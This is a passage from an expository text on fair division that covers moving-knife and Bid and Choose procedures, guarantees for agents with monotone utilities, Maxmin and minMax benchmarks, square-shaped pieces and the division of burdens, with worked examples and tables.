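1. Keep two levels, one that she knows she can secure and one that may be out of reach. At the start these are 0 and her value for the whole manna. Guess the level r halfway between them.
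2. Starting from time 0, find the earliest time at which the slice is worth r, and mark a cut there. Start again from the cut, until there are n − 1 cuts. If the path runs out first, r is too high.
3. Check the last slice, from the final cut to time 1. If it is worth at least r, she can secure r. If it is worth less, r is too high.
4. Replace one of the two levels with r and guess again, until the levels are close enough. Use the cuts from the highest level that passed.

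If a guess r passes, she has n slices worth at least r each, so Γ is at least r by definition. Conversely, suppose Γ is at least r. The first of her equally good slices is worth at least r, so the first greedy cut comes no later than t₁. The second greedy slice therefore starts no later than the second equally good slice and reaches a value of r by t₂, and so on. The last greedy slice contains the last equally good slice, so it is also worth at least r and the guess passes.

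In *Mind the Gap*, Elkind and colleagues use this test for cakes that need gaps between the pieces. They mostly assume additive utility but note that the test works for any monotone utility. Each test takes at most n questions about where to cut and halves the remaining error, so ten tests are enough to find Γ to within about a thousandth of the value of the whole cake.

For Bob, a slice that starts at s first becomes worth r at the smaller of s + r, where the flour reaches r, and √(s² + r), where the butter does.

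| Guess r | First cut | Second cut | Value of last slice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5000 | 0.500 | 0.866 | 0.2500 | too high |
| 0.2500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.7500 | passes |
| 0.3750 | 0.375 | 0.718 | 0.4844 | passes |
| 0.4375 | 0.438 | 0.793 | 0.3711 | too high |
| 0.4063 | 0.406 | 0.756 | 0.4287 | passes |
| 0.4219 | 0.422 | 0.775 | 0.4001 | too high |
| 0.4141 | 0.414 | 0.765 | 0.4145 | passes |

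After seven guesses Bob knows that his guarantee is between 0.4141 and 0.4219. He can stop there and use the cuts in the last row. The proof of the stopping rule only requires each planned slice to be worth at least r, so these cuts guarantee him 0.4141 even though the three slices are not exactly equal.

Step 2 assumes that Bob can say where a slice of a given value ends. He has a formula for this, but someone without one may only be able to say what a particular slice is worth. She can then find each cut by a second bisection, trying a later end when the slice is worth too little and an earlier one when it is worth enough. To know how precise her answer is, she also needs a limit on how fast the value can change as the cut moves. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) treats a harder problem, in which five agents with monotone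 utility want slices that cause almost no envy. Its algorithm also asks the agents only for the values of slices and requires a known limit of this kind.

An agent who answers questions instead of solving equations may never reach the exact value of Γ. Elkind and colleagues prove that when pieces must have a gap between them, no finite series of questions about values and cuts is guaranteed to find the exact level, even for one agent and two pieces. A two-metre gap has the same effect as a utility function that ignores the first two metres of every slice. Such a function is monotone but not additive, so the same difficulty arises here. In practice this matters little, since an agent can make the error as small as she likes.

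### Recomputing after an early stop

An agent can safely keep the stopping points t₁, …, tₙ₋₁ for the whole procedure, but she can often improve on them. Suppose j others have left and the last cut is at s. If she has followed the rule, s is at or before tⱼ. She can now treat what remains as a new problem, with n − j agents and a path that starts at s, and look for n − j equally good slices.

Her new guarantee cannot be lower than the old one. Her old stopping points tⱼ₊₁, …, tₙ₋₁ are still a possible plan for the rest of the path. The first slice of that plan now runs from s to tⱼ₊₁, so it contains the old slice from tⱼ to tⱼ₊₁, and the later slices are unchanged. Every slice is therefore still worth at least Γ, and the best plan for the rest of the path is at least as good. The same argument applies after every later stop, so her guarantee can rise from round to round but never falls.

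Suppose Bob and two bakers divide the tray, and Bob calls first, at 0.414. A baker who keeps her old plan next stops the knife at 0.75. She gets 0.336 if she calls first, but about 0.25 if the other baker calls just before her. Under the rule in *Mind the Gap*, an agent looks in every round for a slice worth her original guarantee, so she would stop the knife at 0.664 and get 0.25. If she recomputes, she stops it at 0.707, which divides the remaining flour equally and secures her 0.293 whichever baker calls first.

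These three plans extend the fixed-position, original-share and equal-fraction rules to monotone utility. As in the additive case, all three secure the original guarantee, but only recomputing secures the largest possible guarantee from each later position. This follows from applying the bad case above to the remaining agents and the rest of the path.

An additive agent who shares the rest of the tray with one other person can aim for half of its value, but this shortcut fails for a monotone agent, who has to compare the two slices. If somebody takes the first 0.1 of the tray and leaves, the rest is worth 0.99 to Bob, and half of that is 0.495. He can do better by stopping the knife at 0.662, where the slice behind it contains 0.562 units of flour and the slice ahead contains 0.562 units of butter.

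## Comparing the guarantee with an equal split

An equal third of each good would be worth 1/3 to either the baker or Bob. On the curved tray, the baker could secure 1/4 and Bob 0.414. To judge such numbers, an agent needs to know the most that any procedure could have guaranteed her, and how much of the gap between her guarantee and the equal split is due to her tastes and how much to the knife path.

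### The range of possible guarantees

An agent's n equally good slices form an equipartition. When her utility is monotone, her guarantee therefore lies in the range that Bogomolnaia and Moulin established, whichever path the knife follows:

minMax(u; n) ≤ Γ(u; n) ≤ Maxmin(u; n).

For an additive agent the two ends of the range coincide, so every path guarantees her the same amount, her proportional share.

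Other agents' guarantees can fall at either end of the range, depending on the knife's path. If the knife sweeps the shares of an agent's best equipartition one after another, she secures her Maxmin. This is because those n shares form an equipartition along the path, each worth her Maxmin, and all equipartitions along one path have the same value. If the knife sweeps the shares of her worst equipartition instead, she secures only her minMax.

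### Tastes for mixtures and tastes for extremes

When the manna is a bundle of goods, an agent's attitude to mixtures determines where the equal split falls in this range.

An agent's preferences are *convex* if a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two, and *concave* if a mixture is never better than the better of the two. The baker's preferences are convex, since she values all the flour or all the butter alone at 0 but half of each at 1/2. Bob's are concave, since he values all of either good alone at 1 but half of each at 1/2.

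The equal-split bundle e contains 1/n of every good. Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that an agent's utility from e equals their Maxmin if their preferences are convex and their minMax if their preferences are concave.

Suppose an agent has convex preferences, and consider all the bundles she strictly prefers to e. Any mixture of two of them is also better than e, so they form a convex set that does not contain e. Geometry then provides a *supporting hyperplane* through e, with all the better bundles on one side. With two goods this is a straight line, and it works like a budget line: there are prices at which every bundle better than e costs more than e. (A better bundle can't lie exactly on the line, because by continuity some slightly cheaper bundles would then also be better than e.)

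However the manna is divided into n bundles, together they cost as much as the whole manna, which is n times the cost of e. At least one bundle therefore costs no more than e and is no better than e, so the worst share in any partition is worth at most u(e). The equal split makes every share worth u(e), so u(e) is her Maxmin.

For the baker and two other agents, a price of 1 for each good works. The equal-split bundle (1/3, 1/3) costs 2/3. Any bundle she prefers contains more than 1/3 of each good, so it costs more than 2/3. The whole manna costs 2, so if it is divided into three bundles, they can't all cost more than 2/3.

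The proof for concave preferences is symmetric. The bundles worse than e form a convex set, so there are prices at which all of them cost less than e. In any partition, some bundle costs at least as much as e and is therefore at least as good as e. The best share is thus always worth at least u(e), and in the equal split it is worth exactly u(e), so u(e) is the agent's minMax.

This explains what happened on the tray, where no path can guarantee the baker more than the equal split or Bob less than that. The table below gives Bogomolnaia and Moulin's benchmarks for three agents and two goods, and the amount each kind of agent can secure on the curved tray. The whole manna is worth 1 to every agent, and the equal split is worth 1/3.

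| Utility | minMax | Guarantee on the tray | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| min{x, y} (the baker) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| √(xy) | 0 | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| (x + y)/2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| √((x² + y²)/2) | 0.333 | 0.346 | 0.414 |
| max{x, y} (Bob) | 0.333 | 0.414 | 0.500 |

The first two agents have the same range, but the one with utility √(xy) loses much less on the tray because she can make up for a shortage of one good with more of the other. The agent in the middle row always trades the goods one for one, so her preferences are both convex and concave and her range is a single point. Bob's Maxmin is at most 1/2 because at most two of the three shares can contain more than half of some good. It is exactly 1/2 because the shares (1/2, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1/2) are each worth 1/2 to him.

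### How the path affects each agent

Suppose the baker and Bob are the only two agents and divide one unit of each good. On the simplest path, the knife has passed t units of flour and t units of butter at time t. A slice from s to t then contains t − s of each good, so each agent values all slices of length 1/n equally, whatever her tastes. Every agent with monotone utility therefore secures exactly her equal-split utility, which is 1/2 for both the baker and Bob.

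If the knife instead passes all the flour before it reaches any butter, the baker can secure only her minMax of 0. If she stops it during the flour, she gets no butter and her share is worth 0. If she waits, Bob may stop it just as the flour runs out, which leaves her with only butter, also worth 0 to her. Bob secures his Maxmin of 1 by planning to stop at that point, where the flour behind the knife and the butter ahead of it are each worth 1 to him.

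All other paths for these two agents follow a simple rule. Suppose the knife has passed *a* units of flour and *b* units of butter.

- The baker values the share behind the knife at min{a, b} and the rest at min{1 − a, 1 − b}, which is 1 − max{a, b}. These are equal when a + b = 1.
- Bob values the share behind the knife at max{a, b} and the rest at 1 − min{a, b}. These are also equal when a + b = 1.

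The baker and Bob therefore both plan to stop the knife when the flour and butter behind it total one unit. The baker secures the smaller of the two amounts, and Bob secures the larger.

| Path | Flour and butter behind the knife | Baker secures | Bob secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods in proportion | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Curved tray | 0.618 and 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.618 |
| Flour first | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |

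A referee can produce any intermediate result by bending the path, but the two guarantees always add up to 1.

The path can affect what additive agents receive, even though it does not change their guarantees. Bogomolnaia and Moulin warn that a single path restricts the possible shares so tightly that the result can be very inefficient. Suppose one agent's utility is 0.9x + 0.1y and the other's is 0.1x + 0.9y. On the proportional path, each gets half of both goods, worth exactly the guaranteed 0.5. On the flour-first path, the flour lover stops the knife after 5/9 of the flour, which is worth 0.5 to her, and the butter lover gets the remaining flour and all the butter, worth about 0.944.

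### Why no rule can guarantee everyone her Maxmin

No division rule can guarantee the baker and Bob utilities that add up to more than 1. If the baker's share is worth α to her, it contains at least α of each good, which leaves Bob a share worth at most 1 − α. Their Maxmin utilities add up to 3/2, so no rule can guarantee every agent her Maxmin, as Moulin shows with this pair.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin construct an example where the conflict is even sharper. It has three agents and nine goods, one unit of each, arranged in a three-by-three grid. Ann needs equal amounts of the three goods in a row, and any row will do. Bob needs the same from a diagonal that runs down to the right, and Cara from a diagonal that runs down to the left. The diagonals wrap around the edges of the grid, so there are three in each direction. Everyone's Maxmin is 1, because the grid splits into three complete rows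 or three complete diagonals of either kind. Everyone's minMax is 0. But every row shares a good with every diagonal, and every diagonal in one direction shares a good with every diagonal in the other. If Ann gets a whole row, Bob and Cara therefore get nothing of value. For the same reason, any two agents' utilities add up to at most 1, so the three agents can't all get more than 1/2.

Aziz, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations*, study agents whose utility is additive across goods but may depend on the amount of each good in any non-decreasing way. They prove that no rule can guarantee all n agents more than 1/n of their Maxmin, so no fixed positive fraction can be guaranteed for every n.

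Their example for three agents has three goods. The first agent gets a value of 1/3 from each good of which she has at least a third. The other two get a value of 1 from each whole good and nothing from part of one. Everyone's Maxmin is 1, because the first agent would put a third of every good in each share, and the others would put one whole good in each. For the other two to get any value, each must receive a whole good, which leaves the first agent with one good, worth 1/3 to her. These utilities jump at a threshold, but continuous utilities that rise steeply just below it lead to the same limit.

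Aziz and colleagues give an algorithm that guarantees each of n agents at least 1/(2n − 1) of her Maxmin, which is 1/5 for three agents. In their example, an equal split would be worth 1 to the first agent and nothing to the other two.

An equal split may therefore be a poor deal for some agents, but no rule can guarantee one kind of agent more without guaranteeing another kind less. Suppose a rule guarantees Bob more than his equal-split utility and everyone else at least theirs. If all the other agents are bakers, each of them must receive at least 1/n of each good. That leaves at most 1/n of each good for Bob, so he can't get more than his equal-split utility.

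A referee who expects the agents to like mixtures should therefore choose the proportional path, which guarantees each agent as much as any rule could. The knife is then unnecessary, because every agent plans to stop at the same points and the referee could simply weigh out equal portions. If all the agents prefer extremes, a path that keeps the goods apart is at least as good for everyone and may be much better. If the referee knows nothing about their tastes, the proportional path at least ensures that nobody's guarantee is worse than an equal split.

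### When every share must be an interval

All these comparisons assume that the agents could receive any bundle, but often they can't. For example, if several people divide a day at a shared workshop and each wants one unbroken session, every partition must cut the day into consecutive intervals.

Every partition into n slices along a path includes a slice worth at most Γ to the agent and one worth at least Γ. If these are the only partitions available, her Maxmin is at most Γ and her minMax is at least Γ. Since Γ is also at most her Maxmin and at least her minMax, all three are equal. In this setting, the moving knife gives every agent with monotone utility the best guarantee that any rule could offer.

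The stopping points may also be unique. In *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents*, Hollender and Rubinstein (2023) prove that an agent has exactly one equipartition into n intervals if lengthening an interval always makes it strictly better for her.

The baker's 1/4 on the curved tray is therefore the most that any procedure could guarantee her if the agents must cut the tray crosswise into three slices. But if they can scoop out the flour and the butter separately, 1/4 is a poor result, because an equal split would give her 1/3.

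A similar method works for roads, although a loop weakens the guarantee. Suppose three agents divide a ring road and each wants one connected stretch. The referee cuts the ring at a point and runs the knife along it as if it were straight. Before the cut, an agent can divide the ring into four stretches she values equally. The cut damages at most one of them, so three remain whole and she can secure at least the value of one stretch. Elkind and colleagues prove a general version for road networks, again on condition that no two agents share a junction. If removing r junctions would eliminate every loop, each of n agents can get a connected piece at least as good as the worst piece in her best partition into n + r pieces.

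### When every piece must be a square

If pieces must have a particular shape, it may be impossible to guarantee each agent even 1/n of the total value. A straight knife that sweeps across a square field gives each agent a strip that she values at 1/n of the field or more, but the strip may be too narrow to use. In *Fair and Square*, Segal-Halevi, Nitzan and colleagues (2017) note that a plot of 10 by 1,000 metres covers a hectare but is hard to build a house on. They study what share a procedure can guarantee each agent if every piece must be a square and some land may remain unallocated.

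Two heirs who divide a uniform square field can each get a square with a quarter of the area, but they can't both get more. To prove such limits in general, Segal-Halevi and colleagues imagine a square desert where only water has value and each corner has a small pool with a quarter of the water. Any square within the desert that touches two pools must contain the desert's centre. Two squares that don't overlap can't both contain the centre, so at least one agent's square touches at most one pool and gives that agent at most 1/4 of the water.

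The construction extends to more agents by replacing one of the corner pools with a tiny cluster of pools arranged on the same principle. Each additional agent requires two more pools. With 2n equal pools, at most n − 1 non-overlapping squares can each contain more than one pool's worth of water, so at least one of the n agents gets no more than 1/(2n) of the water.

For two agents, a bidding procedure guarantees each a square worth the full 1/4 of the field's value to them. If each agent values the whole field at 4, each should get a square worth at least 1.

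1. Divide the field into four equal quarters and ask both agents to value them one at a time, until at least one agent values a quarter at 1 or more.
2. If only one agent does, she takes that quarter. The other values it at less than 1, so the remaining three quarters are worth more than 3 to him in total and at least one of them is worth more than 1.
3. If both do, each marks a square worth exactly 1 inside that quarter, starting from the corner of the field. The agent with the smaller square takes it. It is worth at most 1 to the other agent, so he values the remaining L-shaped land at 3 or more. Three overlapping squares can cover this land, so at least one of them is worth 1 or more to him.

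Step 3 is equivalent to a moving-knife procedure in which a square grows from the corner until someone stops it. The guarantee holds for an agent who bids her true values, whatever the other agent does.

With more agents, the known limits depend on how many sides of the field have a wall, which no plot can cross. On the other sides, plots may extend into worthless land outside the field. The table shows the fraction of the total value that each of n agents can get in a square.

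| Sides with a wall | No procedure can guarantee more than | A known procedure guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 1/(2n) | 1/(4n − 4) |
| Two or three | 1/(2n − 1) | 1/(2n − 1) |
| One | 1/(1.5n − 1) | 1/(2n − 2) |

For three agents and four walls, the two figures are 1/6 and 1/8. Segal-Halevi and colleagues close this gap when all the agents value the land in the same way, as each can then get 1/(2n). Any one agent could therefore divide the field into n squares worth at least 1/(2n) each to her, but the agents may want squares that overlap.

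Allowing rectangles helps surprisingly little if their proportions are limited. If the longer side may be at most R times the shorter, no procedure can guarantee more than 1/(2n − 1) in a field with four walls, however large R is. Without such a limit, the ordinary knife guarantees 1/n.

On a round island, it may be impossible to guarantee an agent any fraction of the total value. If all the value lies in a thin strip along the shore, even an agent who has the island to herself can't find a square that contains much of it. Segal-Halevi and colleagues therefore compare the value of an agent's share with that of the best square she could take if she were alone. For land of any shape, they guarantee each of n agents at least 1/(8n − 6) of that value when the sides of all squares must be parallel to fixed axes.

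An agent can also compare her share with what she could get by dividing the land herself. Elkind, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2021), in *Keep Your Distance*, ask each of n agents to draw 4n − 5 non-overlapping squares, making the least valuable one as valuable as possible. Two agents therefore draw three squares each, and three agents draw seven each. They prove that every agent can always receive one of the squares she drew without it overlapping another agent's square.

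The method gives away the smallest square anyone has drawn. Any square that overlaps it is at least as large and must cover one of its corners or run along one of its sides, so the smallest square can overlap at most four of the squares drawn by any other agent. With three agents, the other two each have at least three intact squares left, and at least one of the first agent's three does not overlap one of the second's. As with the moving knife, an agent is safe because each piece someone else takes can make only a limited part of her plan unusable.

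If one of two agents can draw three squares that each contain a third of the value, she is guaranteed 1/3 of the total, more than the 1/4 she could secure on every square field. Elkind and colleagues left open whether fewer than 4n − 5 squares per agent would be enough for n ≥ 3 agents.

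## Letting the agent who stops choose her share

An agent who stops a moving knife has to take whatever slice of the path lies behind it. On the proportional path, the flour lover and the butter lover each got half of both goods, although each would have traded away her half of the good she hardly cared about. Bogomolnaia and Moulin propose *Bid and Choose*, a rule that replaces the knife with a clock measuring only size. Whoever stops the clock picks any share of the size it shows.

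### The clock and the measure

Before the clock starts, the referee announces a *measure* θ that gives every share a size, such as its weight, area or market price. The sizes of separate parts must add up, the whole manna must have size 1, and every part with positive volume must have positive size.

1. The clock runs from 0 towards 1, and any agent can stop it.
2. The first agent to stop it, at time t₁, picks any share of size t₁ and leaves.
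3. The clock runs on from t₁. The next agent to stop it, at t₂, picks any share of size t₂ − t₁ from what remains, and leaves.
4. This continues until one agent is left, who takes the rest.

The referee breaks ties as with the knife.

Suppose there is one unit each of flour and butter, equally priced, so that a share (x, y) has size (x + y)/2. An agent who stops the clock at time t can take 2t units of goods in any combination. The flour lover's utility is 9x + y and the butter lover's is x + 9y, so each values the whole manna at 10. At t = 5/18, the flour lover can take 5/9 of the flour, which is worth 5 to her, and the butter lover can do the same with butter. Both therefore plan to stop the clock at 5/18. Whoever wins the tie gets 5, and the other gets all of her favourite good and 4/9 of the other, worth about 9.4, whereas both got 5 on the proportional path.

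The rule can produce any partition of the manna. To get a particular one, the agents can line up in any order, and each in turn stops the clock when it has measured out her share.

### What a given size is worth

With Bid and Choose, an agent who plans ahead doesn't know which parts the others will have taken, so she has to assume the worst. If they have taken a total size of s and she stops the clock at t, she can be sure of

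u_θ(s, t) = the minimum, over all shares T of size s, of the value of her best share of size t − s that does not overlap T.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin call this her *indirect utility*. It changes continuously with s and t, and it never falls when t rises, because she can then pick a larger share. It also never rises when s rises. Suppose the others have taken less than s. If they took more until they reached s, she could still find a share of size t − s worth at least u_θ(s, t). That share is available now too, and she can add to it.

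These are the properties that made the calculation work for a fixed path, so the guarantee has the same form:

Γ_θ(u; n) is the maximum, over all sequences 0 = t₀ ≤ t₁ ≤ … ≤ tₙ = 1, of the lowest of the n values u_θ(t₀, t₁), …, u_θ(tₙ₋₁, tₙ).

The best sequence again makes all n values equal, and an agent can find it by bisection. She stops the clock at tₖ if exactly k − 1 others have left, and then picks the best share she can.

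As in the proof for the knife, when k − 1 others have left, the most recent stop came at some time s no later than tₖ₋₁.

- If she stops it at tₖ, her share is worth at least u_θ(s, tₖ). This is at least u_θ(tₖ₋₁, tₖ), which equals Γ_θ.
- If she never gets to stop it, the others have taken a total size of at most tₙ₋₁. What remains is worth at least u_θ(tₙ₋₁, 1), which also equals Γ_θ.

Like every knife path, the rule guarantees an agent something between her minMax and her Maxmin. The proof is short for two agents. Let τ be her stopping point. Her best share of size τ is worth Γ_θ, and the rest of the manna is worth at least that, so her Maxmin is at least Γ_θ. Now let T be the share of size τ whose removal leaves the remaining manna worth the least to her. That remainder is worth Γ_θ, and T is worth at most Γ_θ because no share of size τ is worth more. Neither share in this partition is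 worth more than Γ_θ, so her minMax is at most Γ_θ.

It follows that an additive agent is guaranteed her proportional share whatever measure the referee picks.

### Two goods at equal prices

Bogomolnaia and Moulin work out the guarantee for a manna of one unit each of two equally priced goods, which every agent values at 10 in total. With two agents, each needs only one stopping point t, chosen so that her best share of size t is as good for her as what she would have left if the other agent took whichever share of that size left her worst off.

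**The baker** has utility 10 min{x, y}. If she stops the clock at t, she takes t units of each good, worth 10t. If the other agent stops it just before her, he leaves her worst off by taking 2t units of one good. She then gets 1 − 2t of that good and all of the other, worth 10(1 − 2t). The two values are equal at t = 1/3, so planning to stop then guarantees her about 3.3. An equal split would give her 5.

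For an agent with utility 10√(xy), the best and worst cases involve the same bundles, but more of one good can partly make up for less of the other. The bundle the other agent leaves is worth 10√(1 − 2t) to her, so t satisfies t² = 1 − 2t. This gives t = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 and a guarantee of 4.1, compared with 5 for an equal split.

Bob's utility is 10 max{x, y}, so he takes his whole share in one good and gets 2t units, worth 20t. The other agent hurts him most by taking t units of each good, which leaves Bob a share worth 10(1 − t). Setting 20t = 10(1 − t) gives t = 1/3 and a guarantee of about 6.7, compared with 5 from an equal split.

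The full table for two agents is as follows.

| Utility | Stopping point | minMax | Bid and Choose | Equal split | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min{x, y} | 0.333 | 0 | 3.3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10√(xy) | 0.414 | 0 | 4.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.5(√x + √y)² | 0.444 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5(x + y) | 0.500 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5√(2(x² + y²)) | 0.414 | 5 | 5.9 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 10 max{x, y} | 0.333 | 5 | 6.7 | 5 | 10 |

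With three agents, each needs two stopping points. In all six examples, however much the first agent to leave takes, the next can still pick an equally good share of the same size. If the first stopping point is t, the second is therefore 2t. By then the two others may hold 4t units of goods between them. In the baker's worst case, these are all flour, so she solves t = 1 − 4t, which gives t = 1/5 and a guarantee of 2. In Bob's worst case, they hold 2t units of each good, so he solves 20t = 10(1 − 2t), which gives t = 1/4 and a guarantee of 5.

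| Utility | Stopping points | minMax | Bid and Choose | Equal split | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min{x, y} | 0.200, 0.400 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10√(xy) | 0.236, 0.472 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2.5(√x + √y)² | 0.250, 0.500 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5(x + y) | 0.333, 0.667 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5√(2(x² + y²)) | 0.293, 0.586 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 10 max{x, y} | 0.250, 0.500 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

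In both tables, agents who like mixtures do worse than an equal split, and those who prefer extremes do better. This is true whatever prices the referee sets, because an equal split is worth the Maxmin to agents with convex preferences and the minMax to those with concave ones. With a third agent, the baker's guarantee falls from two thirds of the equal split to three fifths. The last two agents in the three-agent table secure their full Maxmin.

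Bid and Choose is therefore not better for everyone. With one other agent, the baker can secure more on the curved tray (3.8) or the proportional path (5) than under Bid and Choose, although the new rule protects her from a path as bad as the flour-first one.

Agents with the same tastes may also get very different shares. If two bakers both stop the clock at 1/3, the one who wins the tie takes a third of each good, worth 3.3, and the other gets two thirds, worth 6.7. The proportional path would give them 5 each.

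In October 2019 seminar slides, Moulin describes a variant for two agents that can reduce such differences. Both submit sealed bids instead of watching a clock, and the lower bidder may pick a share as large as the *other* agent's bid. Suppose the baker bids 0.333 against an agent with utility 10√(xy), who bids 0.414. Under the plain rule, the baker gets 3.3 and the other agent 6.7. In the variant, the baker can take 0.414 of each good, so they get 4.1 and 5.9. The guarantees stay the same because the higher bidder chose a bid that would protect her even if she lost a share of that size. The variant doesn't help the two bakers, whose bids are equal.

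### The referee's power over the result

Bogomolnaia and Moulin concede that the choice of measure gives the designer of the rule "much, perhaps too much flexibility". For example, suppose the referee in the baker's case prices flour at 0.9 and butter at 0.1, instead of 0.5 each. By time t, the other agent can now take 10t units of butter. The baker solves t = 1 − 10t, and her guarantee drops from 3.3 to 0.9. Bob's rises from 6.7 to 9.1, because he can take the cheap good himself. Equal prices give the baker her highest guarantee, but even that is less than she would get from an equal split.

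The measure doesn't affect what additive agents are guaranteed, but it can affect who gets more than that. At prices of 0.9 and 0.1, the butter lover can take 5/9 of the butter by t ≈ 0.056, while the flour lover would wait until t = 0.5. The butter lover therefore leaves first with 5, and the flour lover gets 9.4. Reversing the prices would reverse their results. A referee who knew their tastes could choose which of them got more while appearing only to set prices.

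Market prices are an obvious choice for a referee who wants to avoid suspicion. *Fair Division with Market Values* (2025) notes that people often settle land disputes using assessors' valuations, but that the parties may disagree about the market value. The agents may then have to agree on prices before they can start the clock.

### What it costs the agents to choose

An agent who stops a knife reveals only when she was willing to stop. Under Bid and Choose, every agent except the last also reveals which share of a given size she likes best. In an earlier draft, Bogomolnaia and Moulin say the rule is roughly comparable to divide and choose in this respect. Someone who expects to bargain with the same people again may prefer the knife because it reveals less about her tastes.

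Planning is also harder than on a fixed path. To compute a single value of her indirect utility, an agent has to consider every share the others might have taken and find her best response to each. The worst case is usually easy to identify with two goods and a simple formula, but it may not be with a dozen goods that she values in complicated combinations, and a mistake could leave her with less than she thought she had secured.

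In return, the agents may get more out of the manna as a whole. In numerical simulations that Moulin reports in his slides, the two-agent rule captured a larger share of the available surplus than the moving knife did, both when agents played safe and when they played equilibrium strategies. The slides don't give the size of the difference or the utilities he simulated, so this is only modest evidence, but it fits the example of the flour lover and the butter lover.

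### Can the guarantee be improved?

A guarantee is *undominated* if no other guarantee is at least as high for every utility function and higher for some. Moulin's 2019 slides list it as proven that the Bid and Choose guarantee is undominated, but his 2022 paper with Bogomolnaia presents this only as a conjecture. The conjecture is true for two agents but, as stated, false for three.

The proof for two agents uses a pair with opposite interests. Write Ω for the whole manna and take any agent with utility u. Give the other agent the utility

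v(S) = u(Ω) − u(Ω \ S),

which is what the first agent would lose if someone took S from the whole manna. If the first agent receives S, the second receives the rest, which is worth u(Ω) − u(S) to him. Their utilities therefore add up to u(Ω), however they divide the manna.

The two agents' guarantees also add up to u(Ω). The second agent's best share of size τ is the share whose loss would hurt the first agent most, and it is worth u(Ω) − Γ_θ to him. If the first agent takes her own best share of size τ, what remains is also worth that much to him. He therefore has the same stopping point as she does, and his guarantee is u(Ω) − Γ_θ. No procedure could guarantee her more without guaranteeing him less. The baker and Bob are such a pair, with guarantees of 3.3 and 6.7 out of a total of 10. The same argument works for two agents and any knife path.

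With three agents, the formula for Γ_θ can understate what an agent is able to secure. Suppose a cook and two others divide 6 kg of flour, 2 kg of butter and 8 kg of margarine, and the clock counts kilograms. The cook needs equal amounts of flour and fat, and a kilogram of margarine replaces only half a kilogram of butter. Her utility for f kg of flour, b of butter and m of margarine is min{f, b + m/2}. According to the formula, she should stop the clock at 2 kg or 5 kg and can secure 1:

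- If nobody has left, she stops it at 2 kg and takes 1 kg of flour and 1 kg of butter.
- If one agent has left with 2 kg, the worst case is that he took all the butter. She then needs 1 kg of flour and 2 kg of margarine, so she stops the clock at 5 kg.
- If both others leave before her with 5 kg in total, the worst case is that they took only flour, which leaves her 1 kg.

But an agent who takes all the butter can't use the same 2 kg to take flour, so the second and third cases can't both be as bad as the formula assumes. The cook can see which case she is in before she plans her second stop, and this lets her secure 1.2. In the first round, she stops the clock at 2.4 kg and takes 1.2 kg each of flour and butter. If someone else leaves first, she looks at how much butter remains.

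- If there is at least 1.2 kg, she again needs a share of 2.4 kg, so she stops the clock at 4.8 kg or earlier. If the other agent stops it just before her, at least 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 kg of flour remains.
- If only r kg of butter remains, with r below 1.2, she uses margarine for the rest of her fat and needs a share of 3.6 − r kg. By the time she stops the clock, the others can have taken at most 6 − r kg, of which 2 − r was butter. They can't have taken more than 4 kg of flour, so at least 2 kg remains.

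In both cases, more than enough fat remains for her too.

Every agent can recompute in this way after someone leaves and still secure at least Γ_θ. The cook can secure more, so the resulting guarantee dominates Γ_θ. Bogomolnaia and Moulin write that no agent can secure more than Γ_θ under the rule. With three or more agents, this holds for an agent who fixes all her stopping points in advance, but not always for one who waits to see what the others take. The figures in the three-agent table are unaffected, because in those examples the first agent to leave can take part of the worst possible combination without making things easier for the next agent. It remains open whether the higher guarantee is itself undominated.

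### Objects that nobody can cut

The two-agent rule also works for indivisible objects, although an agent may not find a stopping point that makes her two cases equal. In an example from Moulin's slides, two agents divide eight balls labelled *a* to *h*, and the measure is the number of balls. The first agent's utility is the length of her longest run of neighbouring letters. The second agent's utility is measured the same way, but with the balls in the order *a, e, c, g, b, f, d, h*. Each can secure a run of 2 by bidding two or three balls, compared with a minMax of 1 and a Maxmin of 4. A knife that passed the balls in alphabetical order would guarantee the first agent 4 but the second only 1.

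*Fair Division with money and prices* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2025) develops a related rule for indivisible goods, *Bid and Sell*, for agents who can also pay each other. With two agents, each bids a total price for all the goods, and the lower bidder becomes the seller. She sets a price for each good so that the prices add up to her bid. The other agent buys whatever he wants at those prices, and she keeps the money and the unsold goods. With four identical goods, an agent who needs only one and values it at 1 can secure 0.8, while an agent who values all four together at 1 and anything less at 0 can secure 0.2. Bogomolnaia and Moulin cite experiments with up to seven goods in which two agents who played safe captured 95% to 99% of the achievable value on average, compared with 45% to 90% under a version of divide and choose with payments. As with Bid and Choose, the safe strategy can be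 hard to compute when there are many different goods.

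## Dividing burdens and mixtures of good and bad

People also have to divide things nobody wants, such as night shifts or a debt. The rules described so far fail here because whoever stops the knife first takes the smallest piece, so everyone would call at once and the agent who lost every tie would bear the whole burden. A small change to the rule makes it work for burdens. A manna with both good and bad parts is harder to divide, and some agents then need a different method.

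### The last to drop takes the piece

Bogomolnaia and Moulin reverse the order in which agents leave.

1. The knife starts at the left end. As the piece behind it grows, each agent drops out at a point of her choice.
2. The last agent to drop takes the piece up to the point where she dropped, and leaves. The referee breaks ties.
3. The others start again from the cut. When only one agent remains, she takes the rest.

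A burden's cost to an agent is her utility for it with the sign reversed. Suppose costs are additive, m agents remain, and what is left would cost an agent C. She drops out when the piece costs her C/m. This limits her cost to at most C/m, and therefore to at most 1/n of the original burden. The proof is the induction used for goods, with the inequalities reversed.

- If she is the last to drop, her piece costs exactly C/m.
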